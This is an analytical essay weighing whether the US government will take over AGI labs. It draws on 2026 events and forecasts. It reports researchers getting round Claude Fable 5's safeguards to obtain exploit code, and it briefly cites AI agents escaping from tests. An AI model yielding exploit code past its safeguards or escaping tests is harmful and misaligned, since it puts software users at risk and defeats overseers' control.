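If the UAE seized the finished one-gigawatt cluster, it might gain more than OpenAI lost. At the output per chip that Aschenbrenner assumes, 500,000 chips could match the thinking of almost 3 million people, but only if the cluster held the weights of an AGI. Without them, the UAE would have fast chips but no frontier model to run on them, and no supplier willing to replace the chips as they aged.

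The priority is therefore to protect the weights. RAND warned that they are much harder to guard in countries whose spies operate against domestic targets, and in Abu Dhabi the head of the host company is also the national security adviser. Washington could limit which weights leave the country. Labs could then run older models abroad and serve the newest to Gulf customers over the internet from the United States, with a fraction of a second's delay. The Biden administration's abandoned controls on weights could have been a basis for such a limit, but the July rule covers chips and servers and does not mention weights.

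A limit on weights would leave some risks in place. Foreign customers could still misuse the newest model remotely. A host with enough chips could train its own model, particularly if a researcher had told it how. And a model considered old may have been the world's best only a year earlier. Even so, the limit would remove most of what makes a seizure frightening, at far less cost than a takeover.

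The attacks so far have come from outside the host country. In March 2026, during the war that began in February, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site was there, near an air base that hosts American troops.

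Emirati officials responded by reconsidering the design. Reuters' sources expect most of the campus to become a network of sites across the country, with interceptors, jamming equipment, and some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned. Dispersal makes it harder for one attack to destroy everything, but each site needs its own power and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A state-run lab with chips in Abu Dhabi would face the same missiles, so the remedy for an Iranian threat is air defence or keeping essential computing elsewhere.

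### When a lab needs the money

Anthropic offers the best evidence for the dependence claim. It first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor, but later changed its mind. Dario Amodei explained why in a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wrote that he wasn't thrilled about the decision, but that there was easily $100 billion or more of capital in the region and rivals were taking it. He also admitted that the hope of further investment could give the Gulf funds some soft power over the company. He planned to seek purely financial investment and resist any other demands from the funds.

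So a lab changed its policy because it needed capital, by its chief executive's own account. This is far from enough to show that investors have dictated a decision about research or safety. But non-voting shares would not remove investors' influence, because an investor can still choose whether to join the next funding round.

If dependence on funders justified a takeover, however, Anthropic's American partners would be a stronger reason than its Gulf ones. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for chip rent carry 9 percent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The $117 billion from the flotation and private sale would cover that bill for almost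 eight years, though Anthropic has many others. Having raised this much from so many investors, Anthropic can more easily refuse a demand from any one fund.

A rule could reduce the remaining risk by capping how much money a lab takes from any one foreign state and requiring the lab to disclose side agreements. It wouldn't catch favours that nobody wrote down or even asked for. A takeover might not end the dependence either, because the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and officials who want that money also have reason to keep Abu Dhabi happy.

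### From these deals to state control

Critics of the July rule mostly want Washington to be stricter about chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who doubts that the UAE has shown it can keep a data centre secure. Neither Warren nor Sobolik argues that the state should run the labs.

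Aschenbrenner comes closest, because he wants a government project and also warned in 2024 against building the largest clusters in the Gulf. He feared that dictatorships would steal the weights, seize the data centres when the race got close, or get their way just by threatening to. But to address this problem he recommended building the clusters in America, using natural gas and looser permitting rules, which would leave the labs private.

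The deals may also strengthen the United States. Soliman argues that the country needs its partners' computing power to outscale China, and that hosting American labs keeps the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" while giving those labs a base for serving Asia and Africa. In return for American technology, the UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres.

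Soliman is probably right about influence in peacetime, since a country that runs its ministries on American models and chips would find it expensive to switch. His claim about total computing is weaker, because chips in Abu Dhabi add to American capacity in a crisis only if the UAE keeps letting Americans use them. The UAE also has influence over the United States. It won its new status after carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran alongside American forces, which suggests that it had something Washington badly wanted.

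The strongest objection to using these deals to justify a takeover is that Washington helped make them. The president announced the campus, and his officials approved the chips and then removed most of the licences. If the government thinks Gulf money and data centres serve the national interest, a lab under its control would probably use both. The same officials would also be making the lab's decisions. Four days before the inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Even so, someone who worries about Gulf influence over a lab has little reason to think White House control would reduce it.

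A supporter of takeover can reply that a future administration might again refuse the UAE this access, as earlier ones did because they feared that the technology would leak to China. That administration could use existing powers to take companies off the approved list, require licences again, or order a fund to sell its shares. G42's authorisation will lapse in April 2027 unless officials renew it or the company becomes American. The new administration could not easily get back the chips already in Abu Dhabi, but taking over OpenAI in San Francisco would not help it do that.

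## Whether a need for control is a need for takeover

If Aschenbrenner is right about military advantage, recognition, security and authority, the state needs some kind of control. His last premise is the stronger claim that only a takeover of development would be enough.

He argues that the state needs four things. It needs secrecy, so that rivals can't steal the weights or methods. It needs command over military use. It needs control of the pace, so that it can speed up development or stop it when a safety test goes badly. And it needs to pool the chips, electricity and researchers of several labs in one effort. If measures short of a takeover can meet these needs, the last premise is false.

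### From reporting duties to a state project

The lightest measure is a duty to report, which requires a lab to tell officials what it is building. Purchasing conditions are the terms a government sets as a customer. Security rules cover staff, buildings and networks. Limits on release or export keep a finished model from some or all users. With an equity stake, the state owns part of the company. A contractor does research that the state orders and pays for. In a single project, the state directs all frontier research.

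| Measure | Secrecy | Command over military use | Control of the pace | Pooled resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | No | No | No, but officials get a warning | No |
| Purchasing conditions | For military versions | Yes, if a lab accepts the terms | No | No |
| Security rules | Yes, as far as anyone can | No | Only by slowing work down | No |
| Limits on release or export | Against misuse by customers, not theft | Officials can deny others a model, not obtain it | Over products, not training | No |
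| Equity stake | No | Only with enough votes | Only with enough votes or a veto | Money, if the state buys new shares |
| Contractor status | For contracted work | Yes | For contracted work | Partly |
| Single state-directed project | Yes, as far as anyone can | Yes | Yes, at home | Yes |

Only the single project meets every need, but a government can combine other measures. It could impose strict security rules, contract for a military version of a model, and pass a law that lets officials block a training run. The lab would still decide what to research. Officials would find it harder to speed the lab up than to stop it, though competition already pushes the lab to move quickly.

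The remaining argument is for pooling the labs' computing power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year. If three equally equipped labs merged, their largest training run could use three times as many chips. At that growth rate, a single lab would reach the same size eight to ten months later, so the merger would gain that much time, minus whatever the labs lost in merging. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war, so to him the gain is worth having. But a government could get part of it without a merger, by ordering cloud companies to serve the leading lab first.

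A lab that becomes a government contractor can end up being taken over. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the Defense Production Act might let a president both compel labs to accept government contracts and control who gets the chips. If the government's own project used all the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would then lose their independence even though their owners stayed the same. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this without Congress or the courts.

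### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work on computer security. A person close to the company, quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

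Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

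At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

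Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. That is the company's own finding, but officials were willing to restore access within weeks, which suggests that they did not consider the flaw catastrophic either.

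Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June, he cleared more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and the clearance covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter also recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

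Sobhan (2026) gives the terms of the final letter in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside them and a share of its computing power.

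The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Under export law, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. The government could reply that a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. But the same law exempts finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, when the models had been off for 11 days.

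The state halted a product within hours without owning any of the company. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It is strong evidence that a government can have real power over a lab without taking it over, but weaker evidence that this power extends to the lab's research. The order covered foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using the models to build the next one, and officials did not choose what Anthropic trained. But a lasting ban on foreign staff would have damaged its research, and the promise about future models gives officials some influence over later releases.

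Officials also did not treat the model as a decisive weapon for long. On 30 June, Sobhan reports, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That evening, the government allowed one of them back on public sale.

The episode did have drawbacks. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five senators complained that "ad hoc and unpredictable" decisions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. That rise reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour, but the worry is reasonable, since a firm can't build its systems on a model that might suddenly become unavailable. The senators wanted Congress to set public standards and companies to have a way to appeal. A takeover would make this problem worse, because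 a secret project with one user would not supply those customers at all.

### Shares in the labs

Most of the equity stakes proposed in 2026 would give the state less power than Lutnick's letter did. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, then worth nearly $43 billion. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Sam Altman wanted every American AI developer to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays oil money to residents. Creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in talks about giving up shares (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

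Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would put half of each large AI company under public ownership, with the shares held by a sovereign wealth fund. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, reports that Sanders also wants board positions. A government with half the votes and seats on the board could help choose the chief executive and the research programme, so the plan could become a takeover if officials used those powers. But Sanders's stated reasons, sharing the profits and giving the public a role in AI's future, don't depend on AGI being a weapon. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, quotes Trump describing government shares in similar terms, as "a partnership with the American public".

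The Trump administration buys shares readily. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion in total. The largest chip deal, for almost 10 percent of Intel, came without board seats. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel isn't equity, according to SAN, but it gives the government a veto over decisions such as closing plants. A golden share in a lab, with a veto over training runs, would give officials far more control than 5 percent of its stock.

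Owning shares could even make the state more reluctant to regulate. If an order to withdraw a model cut the value of an $852 billion company by 10 percent, a state with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with a 50 percent stake almost $43 billion. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sees the same conflict of interest and would put the shares in a separate fund, with limited or no votes, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. That would protect the regulator's independence but remove any control the shares might have given.

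### What "under state authority" means

Grogan argues that AI is coming under government authority, like "every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". His main evidence from 2026 is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. If he is right about every such technology, history seems to support Aschenbrenner's forecast.

The claim holds only if "authority" includes very light controls. Encryption is a good test because governments cared intensely about it. The United States once treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authorisation decode private calls. The proposal failed, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on commercial encryption. Encryption therefore came under state authority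 only if requiring an export licence counts, because the state never directed its development. Advanced chips are another exception if authority requires directing development, since Washington restricts who may buy them but Nvidia decides what to design.

In the broad sense, AI was already under state authority before Aschenbrenner wrote his essays, because the chip restrictions date from 2022. Kalash similarly defines nationalisation to include subsidies, procurement and export controls, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". His definition is useful for describing a trend, but a forecast that has already come true under either definition doesn't help predict whether the labs will merge.

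Grogan's own account also includes an alternative to takeover. He thinks governments can get what they want from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A government with its own copy doesn't depend on a company's terms of use or finances. It can add classified data and develop a secret version while commercial research continues elsewhere. This would work well if open models stay close to the frontier. If one closed lab gets far ahead, the government would need that lab's weights, though it could demand a copy without directing the lab's research.

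### Whether one project would work better

The best argument for a single project is that it would be more likely to pause after an alarming test. If three labs each independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing to pause, all three would agree only about 34 percent of the time. One project with the same caution would pause 70 percent of the time, because it would have no domestic rival to fear. But a regulator with power over all three labs could also halt them together, so the advantage comes from having one decision-maker rather than from state research.

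Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, and warns that a careless one could harm national security more than leaving things as they are. The seven features she proposes include rules for emergency pauses, a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and protected ways for staff to dissent. She also wants the project to plan for diplomacy and develop ways to verify international limits on AI.

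State ownership would provide hardly any of these features automatically. Congress would have to give the board its power, and someone would have to protect dissenters from their superiors. Most of the features would also work in a private lab. Her list is therefore useful to a government that has already decided on takeover, but it gives little reason for one.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought leaned against centralising, though without much confidence. They thought the effects on racing and security were unclear. A merger would end competition between Western labs but might provoke China into a bigger effort. A single project would have less to guard but would attract more determined attacks, and the government could help several labs protect themselves. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate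 power. They favoured work that would make either arrangement safer.

Their caution about racing and security seems right, since nobody has tried either arrangement with superintelligence. The concentration of power is easier to predict because it follows from the project's design. A supporter might still accept it if the alternative were defeat by a dictatorship, so the choice depends on how likely such a defeat is and whether racing would prevent it.

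### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A losing rival would then expect to be subjugated, so it might attack before the leader finished. The leader would have to cut corners to stay ahead, which raises the risk of losing control of the system. Even if the leader won without losing control, the few people in command would have enough power to end democracy at home.

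Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

A calculation with invented values shows the difference. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 6, racing against a rival that also races is worth 3, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10p and that of racing is 6p + 3(1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 3/7, about 43 percent. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better at every value of p.

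The argument therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. Considered alone, a decisive advantage suggests that it is, because the winner could disarm its rivals. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint must also assume that superintelligence would be hard to control or that the loser could strike first. Aschenbrenner takes both dangers seriously, so the argument works against him. It would be weaker against someone who thought that control would be easy and that a secret project could finish before anyone noticed.

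Private labs can race too, so the paper doesn't show that private development is safe. But a national project announced for military reasons would make its purpose plain to rivals and give them a stronger motive to sabotage it. Aschenbrenner could answer that a government can promise restraint only if it controls its own labs. It does need control, but a legal power to stop training runs, together with inspections that the other side trusts, would be enough. The paper's argument weakens the recommendation more than the forecast, because governments have entered ruinous arms races before.

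### When progress is very fast

The most serious reply in defense of Aschenbrenner's view is that lesser measures would be too slow once AI automated AI research. In June, officials issued their order three days after the release, and the two sides then took 18 days to settle it. If research moved ten times faster than normal, those 18 days would bring six months of progress, and a lab that now produces a new generation of models every year would produce one about every 36 days. The voluntary review in Trump's June order can last 30 days, so officials would barely finish reviewing one model before the next arrived.

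Limits on release also take effect late. Anthropic spent the month before launch strengthening Fable 5's safeguards, and a model at that stage could already be doing research inside the company. During very rapid progress, a month of internal use would produce as much as ten months of ordinary research, and a ban on serving customers would not prevent that use.

Part of this problem comes from badly designed rules. Rules can require reports when a lab reaches a given level of progress, instead of on fixed dates. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports every quarter and also after each set increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Aschenbrenner expects the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in a year. At that rate, officials who received only quarterly reports would hear from the lab after each 18-fold increase, but a report at every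 doubling would reach them about every 22 days.

Officials can also require a lab to get their approval before it starts a large training run, so that a slow review delays the lab without putting the government further behind. An inspector on the premises could halt a run immediately. Urgent warnings can also travel quickly. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a channel that American agencies set up in 1959 for critical intelligence cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. None of these measures requires the state to employ the researchers, but all of them have to be in place beforehand.

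However, a country that delays loses ground to any foreign rival that doesn't. A government that wanted to go as fast as it safely could would need to do more than approve or block development. It might want to move half of a lab's chips to safety research, or send the lab's best engineers to help a competitor with a more promising method. Takeover has an advantage here because a project director could order these changes in an afternoon, while a regulator would have to negotiate them.

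But if a takeover takes about a year to set up, as the history of the atomic bomb suggests, a government that waited for the burst of progress to begin would still be moving researchers into secure buildings when the burst ended. To have a working project in time, it would have to take over before anyone knew whether the burst was coming. The reply therefore supports an early takeover based on a guess, or emergency powers prepared in advance, more than a takeover in the middle of a crisis.

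Emergency powers could also grow into a takeover. An official who can block a training run can instead approve it on the condition that the lab uses a third of its chips for safety work, drops one line of research or starts another. A state that attached such conditions to every run would be directing the research, which counts as a takeover under the definition used here, even if the company kept its owners and staff.

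## Combining the premises and finding the weakest

We can turn Aschenbrenner's argument into a forecast by estimating how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the estimates. Security and authority can share one estimate because he needs only one of them to show that private firms are inadequate. If the firms had a 50 percent chance of failing on security and, independently, a 40 percent chance of failing on authority, their chance of failing on at least one would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent.

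This leaves four factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(takeover) = P(M) × P(R | M) × P(I | M, R) × P(T | M, R, I)

- M: AGI gives a decisive military advantage.
- R: the government recognises this in time.
- I: private firms are inadequate.
- T: the state takes over development instead of settling for lesser control.

Suppose the four figures are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. They are illustrations, not measurements. Their product is 0.063, or about 6 percent.

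| Premise | Figure | Result if the premise were certain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | 0.6 | 10.5% | 1.7 times |
| Timely recognition | 0.5 | 12.6% | 2 times |
| Private firms inadequate | 0.7 | 9% | 1.4 times |
| Takeover, not lesser control | 0.3 | 21% | 3.3 times |

Doubling the last figure to 0.6 doubles the result to about 13 percent. Even if takeover were certain once the other premises held, the result would be 21 percent. For a takeover to be more likely than not, four equal figures would each have to be above 0.84. Someone as sure of the forecast as Aschenbrenner must therefore be very sure of every premise, or expect a takeover for some other reason.

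### When the premises rise and fall together

The probability of recognition should be estimated on the assumption that AGI really is decisive. Multiplying four separate guesses about the world as it seems today would ignore that the premises probably depend on one another. A clear demonstration of AGI's military power would alarm officials, attract more spies to the labs and make mild regulation look inadequate.

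Suppose AGI's military power is equally likely to turn out plain or ambiguous, and that within each scenario the premises are independent.

| Premise | Power is plain | Power is ambiguous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Timely recognition | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Private firms inadequate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Takeover, not lesser control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of takeover | 32% | 0.3% | 16% |

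The averages are the same as the original four figures, but the probability of takeover is 16 percent instead of 6. Almost all of that 16 percent comes from the scenario in which AGI's power is plain. Estimating each premise assuming the earlier ones hold would give 0.6, 0.65, 0.87 and 0.48, which multiply to 16 percent.

Dependence doesn't always raise the result this much, because officials who expect AGI to decide wars may still prefer to leave the labs alone. If the last figure were 0.2 when AGI's power was clear and 0.4 when it was ambiguous, the result would be only 7 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether fear of a rival would make officials seize the labs or leave them alone.

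### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can produce a misleadingly low number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account of three mistakes behind it. People don't revise their later estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones.

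Yudkowsky's main example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about an even chance at each, for a combined chance of less than 2 percent. But a candidate who had survived five stages would have shown that the original doubts about him were mistaken, so his chance at the sixth should have been much better than even.

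The same mistake is easy to make with the takeover premise. Suppose a sceptic splits it into five steps: the president decides to act, Congress pays, the courts allow it, enough researchers stay, and officials learn to direct them. If the sceptic gives each step a probability of 0.7, the premise falls from 0.3 to 0.17 and the whole forecast from 6.3 to 3.5 percent. To keep the premise at 0.3, each step would need about 0.79. Few people can tell a 70 percent chance from a 79 percent one by intuition, but using the lower figure for all five steps nearly halves the forecast.

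jefftk defends multiplying stages, provided each estimate takes the earlier ones into account. He points out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many people will go from first contact to a purchase, and that it works better than guessing the final number directly. But a business can count what its customers did at each step, whereas nobody has watched a government respond to AGI. The method is still useful here because it makes people say which premise they doubt. It doesn't make the 6 percent precise.

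### Takeovers by another route

The 6 percent also leaves out several ways that a takeover could happen:

- Officials could wrongly believe that AGI is decisive. If there were a 20 percent chance of this in worlds where it isn't, and the last two figures stayed the same, this would add 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 1.7 percentage points.
- Officials could recognise the stakes only after a lab had AGI, and take over then. If they always recognised them eventually, and late governments took over as often as prompt ones, the original result would double to about 13 percent.
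- The state could take over for reasons that have nothing to do with war.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recommend nationalizing the labs if they fail commercially. In June, Fortune (2026) called it a bailout for the government to take stakes in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic was a partial exception because it was on course for its first profitable quarter, but its finances were still fragile.

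If non-military reasons gave an independent 5 percent chance of takeover, the total probability would rise from 6.3 percent to 1 − 0.937 × 0.95, or about 11 percent. A takeover for those reasons would fulfill the forecast of state control but wouldn't support Aschenbrenner's explanation for it.

### What forecasters expect

The most careful published estimate comes from a 2025 workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports the views of the participants, who were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They assumed that someone in the United States had developed an AI that makes AI research ten times faster by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a US government project had built and acquired the first such system.

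The average answer was 34 percent. Experts averaged 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. Their 90 percent confidence intervals were wide, running on average from 11 to 61 percent.

| Form of government project | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A government lab does all the work | 4% | 4% |
| The state nationalises a company partway through | 4% | 8% |
| The state legally compels a company to build the system | 3% | 11% |
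| The state coordinates several labs in one project | 14% | 25% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | 34% |

The same eleven people therefore give 4 percent for nationalisation in the narrow sense and 34 percent for any government-led project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as government-led if officials decide when development starts and stops and also acquire the finished model, even if a private firm chooses the training methods. A law that let officials halt training and made labs hand over a copy of the model might qualify, although under the definition used here it would be control short of takeover.

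In another respect, their definition is too narrow for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because it excludes a government that seizes a model after a lab has finished it. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system at that stage. Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if there were one, which makes a project under those agencies about 16 percent likely overall. The chance of a takeover for military reasons could be higher, because a civilian department could also run a project for those reasons.

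The participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects among them but only 23 percent of the past AI models. None of the 35 cases involved nationalisation. Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall estimates because of the data, mostly by small amounts.

Forecasts on public sites, such as Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold, span a much wider range. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers AI projects as well as companies. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) is about whether that group will be part of a government project, regardless of when AGI arrives.

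Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires dominant control and excludes ordinary contracts, but would count the NSA copying OpenAI's technology. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* uses conditions from Aschenbrenner's essay, including at least 200 researchers moving to a secure location. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* is far looser, since either government could meet it by investing $10 billion in one AI project.

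Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* covers two kinds of nationalisation. The "hard" kind requires majority ownership or comprehensive control. A company counts as nationalised in the "soft" sense if the government places permanent liaisons with broad oversight powers in it and makes it follow unusually strict cybersecurity rules.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
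|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | "Soft" nationalisation of any frontier company | Start of 2030 | 78% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Manifold | $10 billion project in the US or China | 2030 | 77% | 7 | April 2026 |
| Manifold | "Hard" nationalisation of any frontier company | Start of 2030 | 47% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Manifold | Project on Aschenbrenner's conditions | Before 2029 | 35% | 42 | January 2025 |
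| Manifold | US control of OpenAI or its main technologies | Before 2030 | 21% | 88 | February 2026 |
| Metaculus | US control of any American AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% | 82 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | First AGI comes from a government project | None soon | 11% | 94 | October 2025 |

The highest figures come from the most loosely defined questions and the fewest people. The small markets are also inconsistent with each other. In September 2025, Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23 percent, while the "hard" question stood at 47 percent. Each had nine traders, and a one-year difference in their deadlines can hardly explain the gap.

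More than 80 people answered each of the last three questions in the table, and their estimates run from 11 to 21 percent. These questions cover takeovers for any reason, so the illustrative 11 percent that includes a non-military route is the fairer comparison. Most of the forecasts predate the clashes between Washington and Anthropic in 2026, so they may be out of date.

In July 2026, the median of 91 Metaculus forecasts for the launch of a government "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028. But a government could launch such a project without taking over the private labs, and the labs could still reach AGI first.

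Forecasters also considered lighter controls more likely. In August 2025, 60 Metaculus forecasters collectively put the chance at 40 percent that the US government would, before 2028, require security clearances for the people who lead research on the top models (*Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees*, 2025). That is twice the probability given to government control of any AI company or project, even though that forecast covered an extra year.

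The recent trend is unclear. Traders' estimate for government control of OpenAI fell from 37 percent on Manifold in November 2024 to 21 percent in February 2026. But the estimate for nationalisation of a top American lab by 2030 rose from 42 percent on Manifold in February 2025 to 65 percent in June 2026 in CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* The CoinRithm listing had 39 forecasters and no rules for deciding the result, and some of them may have been thinking of government shareholdings. Trump has since said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

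These forecasts are not independent confirmation of Aschenbrenner's argument either. Manifold marks a 15-point rise in the OpenAI market when he published *Situational Awareness*.

### Three ways a premise can be weakest

"Weakest" could mean the least probable premise, the least supported by evidence, or the most able to change the conclusion. Low probability and poor evidence are different problems. We know that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but someone who gives AGI a 60 percent chance of being militarily decisive is mostly guessing.

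Reasonable estimates might range from 0.2 to 0.9 for military advantage, 0.3 to 0.8 for recognition, 0.5 to 0.9 for the inadequacy of private firms, and 0.1 to 0.7 for takeover. The last column shows how the result changes when one figure varies across its range and the others stay at their original values.

| Premise | Rank: least probable | Rank: least supported | Rank: most able to change the result |
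|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | 3rd (0.6) | 1st | 2nd (2.1% to 9.5%) |
| Timely recognition | 2nd (0.5) | 3rd | 3rd (3.8% to 10.1%) |
| Private firms inadequate | 4th (0.7) | 4th | 4th (4.5% to 8.1%) |
| Takeover, not lesser control | 1st (0.3) | 2nd | 1st (2.1% to 14.7%) |

The premise that states will take over AGI developers is the least probable, because governments have usually chosen measures short of takeover, as Washington did with Anthropic's models, Starlink and advanced chips. However, none of these cases involved a weapon that officials thought would decide a war, which is a good reason not to put the probability near zero.

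The ranking depends on what kind of AI the first premise describes. Even for superintelligence, 0.6 is generous, given how hard it would be to find every submarine and build the weapons before a rival caught up. For AGI that never led to superintelligence, military advantage over a nuclear power would probably be the least likely premise.

The premise about military advantage has the least evidence, whichever kind of AI we consider. The Gulf War involved no nuclear deterrent, and the plans for disarming a nuclear power exist only on paper. Takeover has the next least evidence, because the lighter controls of 2026 are real cases but none occurred during very rapid AI progress. Recognition can be checked against a long historical record and a year of official actions. The inadequacy of private firms has the best support, including known methods of theft and AI agents that escaped from tests,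 though the evidence is much stronger on security than on authority.

The takeover premise can also change the forecast most, because its figure is low and people can reasonably disagree widely about it. The military advantage premise matters more to the recommendation that the state should take over than it does in this table. Officials who wrongly believed in a decisive weapon could still take over the labs, as the forecast predicts, but their mistake would not give them a good military reason to do so.
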